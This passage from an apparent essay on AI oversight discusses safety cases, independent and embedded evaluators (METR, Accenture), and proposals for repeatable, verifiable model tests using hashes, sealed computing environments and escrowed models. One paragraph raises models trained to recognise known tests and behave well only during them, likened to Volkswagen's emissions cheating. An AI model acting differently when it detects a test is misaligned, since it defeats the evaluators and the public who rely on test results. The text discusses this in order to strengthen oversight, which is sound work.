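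Weak evidence can still support a decision, as long as the decision takes that weakness into account. Transformer reported that the phrase "we cannot rule out" kept appearing in the system cards of February 2026. If a developer has to show that its model is safe, that phrase means it hasn't done so. OpenAI drew roughly that conclusion about GPT-5.3-Codex. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached its "High" threshold for cyberattacks, but took a precautionary approach anyway. For the laboratory claim, the equivalent would be to keep strong filters until a better trial shows they are unnecessary.

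### Reviewers and embedded evaluators

Most people will never read the chat logs, so they have to rely on somebody who has. A Fortune article (2026) objects that developers evaluate the safety of their own models and decide which failures matter and what the public should know about them. An independent reviewer can change that only if they read more than the public does and are free to disagree with the developer.

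METR's investigation at Anthropic shows how valuable this can be. Over about 11 weeks, METR studied internal data, interviewed employees, and compared the public version of the company's August risk report with the private one. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. No member of the public could have discovered this, because every sentence in the public report might have been true. But the redactions also limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration, so readers did not learn exactly how much the public report had understated it.

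Embedded evaluators go further by working inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They could examine the laboratory claim while the developer was still writing it, ask why the developer chose a limit of 2, read the chat logs, and check that the released product uses the filters described in the safety case. A reviewer who arrives a week before release has little time for these checks.

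The main doubts concern who the evaluators are and how many there are. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture fails. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. METR accepts model access and computing credits from developers, but not payment.

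In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that six people can't audit a frontier developer. He noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. His employer sells security services, but his point is sound, since six people can't read everything that a large company's researchers produce. A traceable safety case would be most useful to reviewers in this position, because they could start with the open claims and follow each one to its evidence.

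Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. Two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. Even if the company is right, an employee who has heard the story may hesitate to tell an evaluator that the filters failed a test.

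An evaluator who finds a problem may have no power to act on it. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, an American bill that would embed outside evaluators in frontier developers. Bogen, who used to lead responsible AI work at Meta, argues that outside testers can't change what companies do without other tools. Even an evaluator without such powers can report to the public which step of the argument is weakest.

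### Tests that outsiders can repeat

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, would reduce the need to trust a reviewer. Outsiders currently can't confirm that the model they use is the one the developer tested, or that the published transcripts are complete. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, proposes three steps:

- The developer publishes a hash with every version it releases. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. The developer also runs the model so that the same input always gives the same output.
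- The developer carries out the system card's tests inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that can prove which program it ran. The environment records every input and the full transcript, and nobody can alter the record afterwards.
- The developer deposits an exact copy of the model with a third party, and commits in advance to when the public may have it, for example once freely available models are at least as dangerous. Anyone can then repeat the tests and compare the results with the record.

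Until that release, a developer could use zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model.

The second step is already possible on a small scale. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by AVERI, a research institute that studies how to verify AI systems. After Google and AVERI both approved the code, the model and the test questions, both encrypted, entered a sealed environment on Google's computers. Google couldn't read the questions, AVERI couldn't copy the model, and only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers.

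Secret questions also help with a common objection to public tests. A commenter on Marcus's *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI* points out that developers could train models to recognise a known test and behave well during it, much as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests. The two schemes could be combined by keeping the questions secret until the test is over and publishing them afterwards. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests a simpler division, in which the American government would publish one set of model evaluations and keep others classified.

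Tang's proposal would have helped with GPT-5.5. If OpenAI had published one hash of the configuration that the AI Security Institute tested and another of the configuration that OpenAI released, anyone could have seen that they differed. But each hash would have to cover the model, its filters and the instructions that OpenAI gives it. A hash could not cover the staff who watch for misuse and close accounts, although the safety argument may depend on them.

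A repeatable test proves what a model answered, but not whether the question was a good one. It also can't repeat the laboratory trial, because a computer can't rerun eight weeks of students learning to grow cells. It could, however, keep the trial's evidence useful for longer. If the researchers kept the participants' questions in a secure archive, a sealed environment could put the same questions to each new model, and experts who didn't know which model had answered could score the results. The scores would not replace a new trial, because real participants would have asked different follow-up questions after better answers. But if the scores rose sharply, the developer would at least know that assumption (a) in the engineer's entry had probably failed.
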